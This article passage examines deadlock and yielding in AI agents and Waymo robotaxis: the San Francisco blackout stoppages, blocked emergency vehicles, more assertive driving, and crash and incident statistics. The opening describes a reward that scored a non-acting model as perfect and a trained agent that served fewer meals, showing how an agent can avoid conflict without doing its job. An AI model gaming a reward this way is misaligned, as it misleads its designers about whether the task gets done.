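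A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored exactly 1.0 in every test without serving a meal. It served none because the software couldn't interpret its replies as actions, not because it had decided to wait. A designer who looked only at the reward would have mistaken this failure for perfect coordination.

An agent trained on such a reward could learn to avoid conflict without doing its job. After Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on this reward, it averaged 0.2 meals per run instead of 0.5, and its deadlock rate went from 87% to 90%. This was a single training run, and the reward didn't change significantly, so the result doesn't show that the formula caused the drop in meals. They suggest giving the bonus for avoiding deadlock only to groups that also serve meals, but haven't tested whether this improves behaviour.

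## Robotaxis that wait in the road

In August 2026, ABC News shared a 21-second video online of two driverless taxis stopped at an intersection in Miami Beach, Florida. Both belong to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Miami New Times reports that traffic builds up behind one of the cars while the person filming says they "can't figure it out". Then one car turns right, and people cheer.

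This may have been a polite standoff like the one at the doorway. Both cars came from the same company, and identical planners can get stuck by making the same move. But the clip doesn't show where the second car was heading. If it was going to turn left into the same road, the two had a goal conflict, and normal traffic rules would have settled who went first, because a driver turning left gives way to oncoming traffic. Otherwise it may have been waiting for a pedestrian outside the picture, or for an answer from Waymo's staff. The clip also doesn't show what ended the wait. Miami New Times couldn't establish when the encounter happened, and Waymo didn't immediately answer its questions.

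In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, which a bystander also called a standoff. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, two of the cars had hit each other and stopped, and a third then drove up and waited for them to move. The jam ended only after a Waymo employee arrived.

The first two cars had a reason to stay put other than giving way, since drivers normally stop after a collision. The third car was waiting for them, but the wait wasn't mutual. The first two may have collided because each expected the other to yield, which would be the opposite of both giving way, but the person who filmed them arrived after the collision.

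### Asking permission at a dark traffic light

A much larger stoppage of Waymo cars happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) states that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

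The waiting car is deferring to a remote worker's judgement over its own. The drivers around it see only a car that doesn't take its turn, and waving it on won't help because it is waiting for the remote worker.

For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

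The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

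Most crossings went smoothly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

Some accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours, and The Voice of San Francisco points out that some must therefore have stopped more than once.

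### How a queue stops a fleet

Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Seventy assistants can be plenty on a normal day but far too few when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars are in a blackout and all 70 assistants are free to help them. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request per ten minutes of driving, 80 arrive per minute and no car waits long. But if nearly every traffic light is dark and each car sends a request after two minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 400 requests a minute. The queue would then grow until only 280 cars were moving, because 280 cars send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. The other 520 cars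 would be stopped, each waiting nearly four minutes for an answer.

The cars in this example aren't deadlocked, because the assistants aren't waiting for them and every car eventually gets an answer. But the order of the answers matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in images of the outage were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still can't move because the car in front is waiting for its own answer. Smith therefore suggests that some cars need help before others, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

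Smith also questions whether a car that stops like this should count as fully driverless. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help, while a level 3 car can rely on someone to take over. He argues that level 3 may be the better description of a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current size. It can mark a region as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It also receives an alert when requests suddenly rise. As a result, it expects its cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively".

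Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, so the value of the change depends on how often the checks used to catch one. The checks can also be wrong. Robotaxi companies claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows remote assistance needs to be regulated.

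### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

At 5:46 pm on the day of the outage, San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its rides nine minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the mayor kept texting for another three hours.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

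In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders had to move, and otherwise declines to speculate about the responders' experience. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a car can delay an ambulance without anyone having to move it.

Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the city's supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so getting through by phone doesn't always solve the problem. Most operators aren't supposed to move the cars. Waymo's remote assistants advise the car but do not drive it, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

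On 1 March 2026, a single Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting in the centre of Austin, Texas, in which a gunman killed three people. Commander Roger Patterson of the local emergency medical service told city committees in April that the car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, and that the ambulance had to take another route, according to the Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that both Waymo and the emergency service confirmed that a bystander's video shows the car blocking the ambulance.

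The car had been picking up a passenger. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, reports that the car blocked the road for more than a minute and that an officer got in and told the remote operator it had to move. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes the car in the video creeping forward, stopping again while still in the way, and finally pulling into a parking structure.

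The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the encounter didn't significantly hinder the emergency response. But the video may show only part of what happened that night, because the AI Incident Database lists a local news report in which officials said up to five Waymos blocked first responders.

None of these accounts explains why the car stopped where it did. It may have been yielding badly. Drivers are supposed to pull over for flashing lights, and a car that stops in the middle of the street delays itself without making room, like the robots that froze in the evacuation game.

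California has since written rules for such emergencies, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials can declare a zone that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if they are already inside. This should help most with cars that are still some distance away, because a car already stuck in front of an ambulance must be able to move before it can leave.

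### Cars that stopped being polite

Waymo began making its cars less deferential well before the outage. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He calls this "really necessary" for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

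Earlier Waymos always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time, as Bindley recalls in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). This prevents a standoff with a driver who is ready to go, but in steady traffic it can lead to starvation, in which the car keeps waiting for its turn. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better.

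Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they also aren't supposed to obstruct traffic. Most people would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

There is a strong case for this kind of assertiveness when a car would otherwise wait indefinitely, and it is consistent with the simulator study, in which drivers hesitated most with a car that always yielded. But some reported behaviour is harder to defend. A man on a crosswalk saw a Waymo accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another set off at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. Waymo says its cars are designed to follow the rules of the road. These are individual reports, and they don't show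 that the new programming caused any of the incidents.

Bindley's article appeared 18 days before the outage, so the cars were already more assertive at ordinary four-way stops when the outage began. They still waited for permission at dark traffic lights because a separate procedure governed what they did there. Making a car more assertive in one situation doesn't necessarily make it more assertive in others.

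### Trying to pass the police

On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were holding a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so debris could be cleared. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across the lanes and all other traffic stays behind them.

In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the car in the video edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and then hesitating. An officer then swerves into the gap. The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to hold the Waymo back and that it eventually stayed behind with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

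The video doesn't show whether the more assertive programming was to blame. The software may not have recognised the patrol cars' weaving as an order to stay back. Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, admits that his first traffic break confused him too. He slowed down because common sense told him not to race a police car that was swerving with its lights on.

Comparing Ludwick's delivery truck with the patrol cars shows why the right response is hard to program. Both are slow and in the way, with room to pass. Passing the truck clears the road, but passing the patrol cars could take the robotaxi towards people who believe the road ahead is closed. The robotaxi has to determine why the vehicle in front is slow before deciding whether to pass.

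Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department as calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's main reason was that Waymos kept driving into construction zones, as three had done the day before the traffic break. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones. It suspended freeway rides in every market.

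The cause is better documented for construction zones than for the traffic break. Waymo had recalled 3,871 cars in June over similar incidents. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may have either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car could drive into a closed lane because it was avoiding another hazard. The department told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that the November incidents happened even though Waymo had taken corrective action.

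Waymo issued another recall later in November. Hogan reports that it covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. A robotaxi there has to defer to whoever is directing traffic and then set off promptly when waved on, so deferring too much or too little can cause trouble.

### What a video can't count

These incidents don't show how often robotaxis block the road or push ahead. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. If one trip in 100,000 included a standoff worth filming, there would be about five a week, enough for a steady supply of clips. If one in 1,000 did, there would be about 500, but people might film and share only a handful, so both rates could produce a similar number of clips.

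View counts are even weaker evidence of how often robotaxis get stuck. The traffic-break video had more than 3.3 million views, but it showed one car on one day. Several videos from the same place are more informative, though they leave out the uneventful trips. In FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, residents describe Waymos that repeatedly got stuck at the same right turn over several days. That suggests a problem with the corner or with how the software handles it, but nobody counted the cars that turned there without trouble, and the cause remained unclear.

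Counts of incidents can also mislead when the fleet is growing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving self-driving cars in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The distance driven grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents nearly doubled while the rate fell by about 40%.

The 2025 estimate is partly a guess. Waymo publishes its mileage only at milestones, and the paper scales this up to all driverless miles by assuming that Waymo's share is the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a 2025 rate somewhere between 4 and 7 incidents per million miles, which is still lower than the 2024 rate.

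*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a much lower rate, 1.67 incidents per million miles. It also gives a figure for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but advises caution about comparing the two. Its incidents come from several places while its miles come only from California, and the incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report.

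Official figures can be just as easy to misuse. The California Assembly Transportation Committee cites 927 crashes that self-driving car companies reported to the federal regulator in 12 months. It also says Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the crashes by the miles would produce a meaningless rate, because the crash count includes other companies and the periods don't match.

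The better studies take their crash counts and mileage from the same cars, and their results favour Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews a study by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of those reported to the police was 55% lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025.

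A later study of 56.7 million miles compared crashes by type and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Intersections are where drivers most often have to give way, so deference may be part of the reason. Better attention or faster braking may be too, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. Most of this driving took place before Waymo's cars became noticeably more assertive.

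Outsiders can't calculate a similar rate for stops. Waymo at first claimed its stoppage figures for the outage were confidential, then disclosed them voluntarily, but it still reserves the right to keep those in its quarterly reports confidential. At the hearing in San Francisco, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Who bears the cost of a stop

A car that stands still at a dark intersection can't drive into anyone, and its passenger may well be safer than in the middle of disorderly cross-traffic. Most of the burden falls on other people. The 1,593 stops during the outage lasted at least two minutes each, for a total of at least 53 hours. If five vehicles had been stuck behind each stopped car, their drivers would have lost another 265 hours. Crash statistics don't include any of this lost time or the ambulance's 40-minute delay.

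Going ahead can be worse than waiting. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymos blocked intersections, apparently because they wouldn't drive through the water. One stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused its service in the city.

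A car that pulls over before it reaches the water or the dark intersection avoids both kinds of trouble. This is a form of early yielding, and Waymo eventually did something similar during the outage when it directed its cars to pull over and park. But it only works while the car still has somewhere to pull over. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos in traffic. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out.
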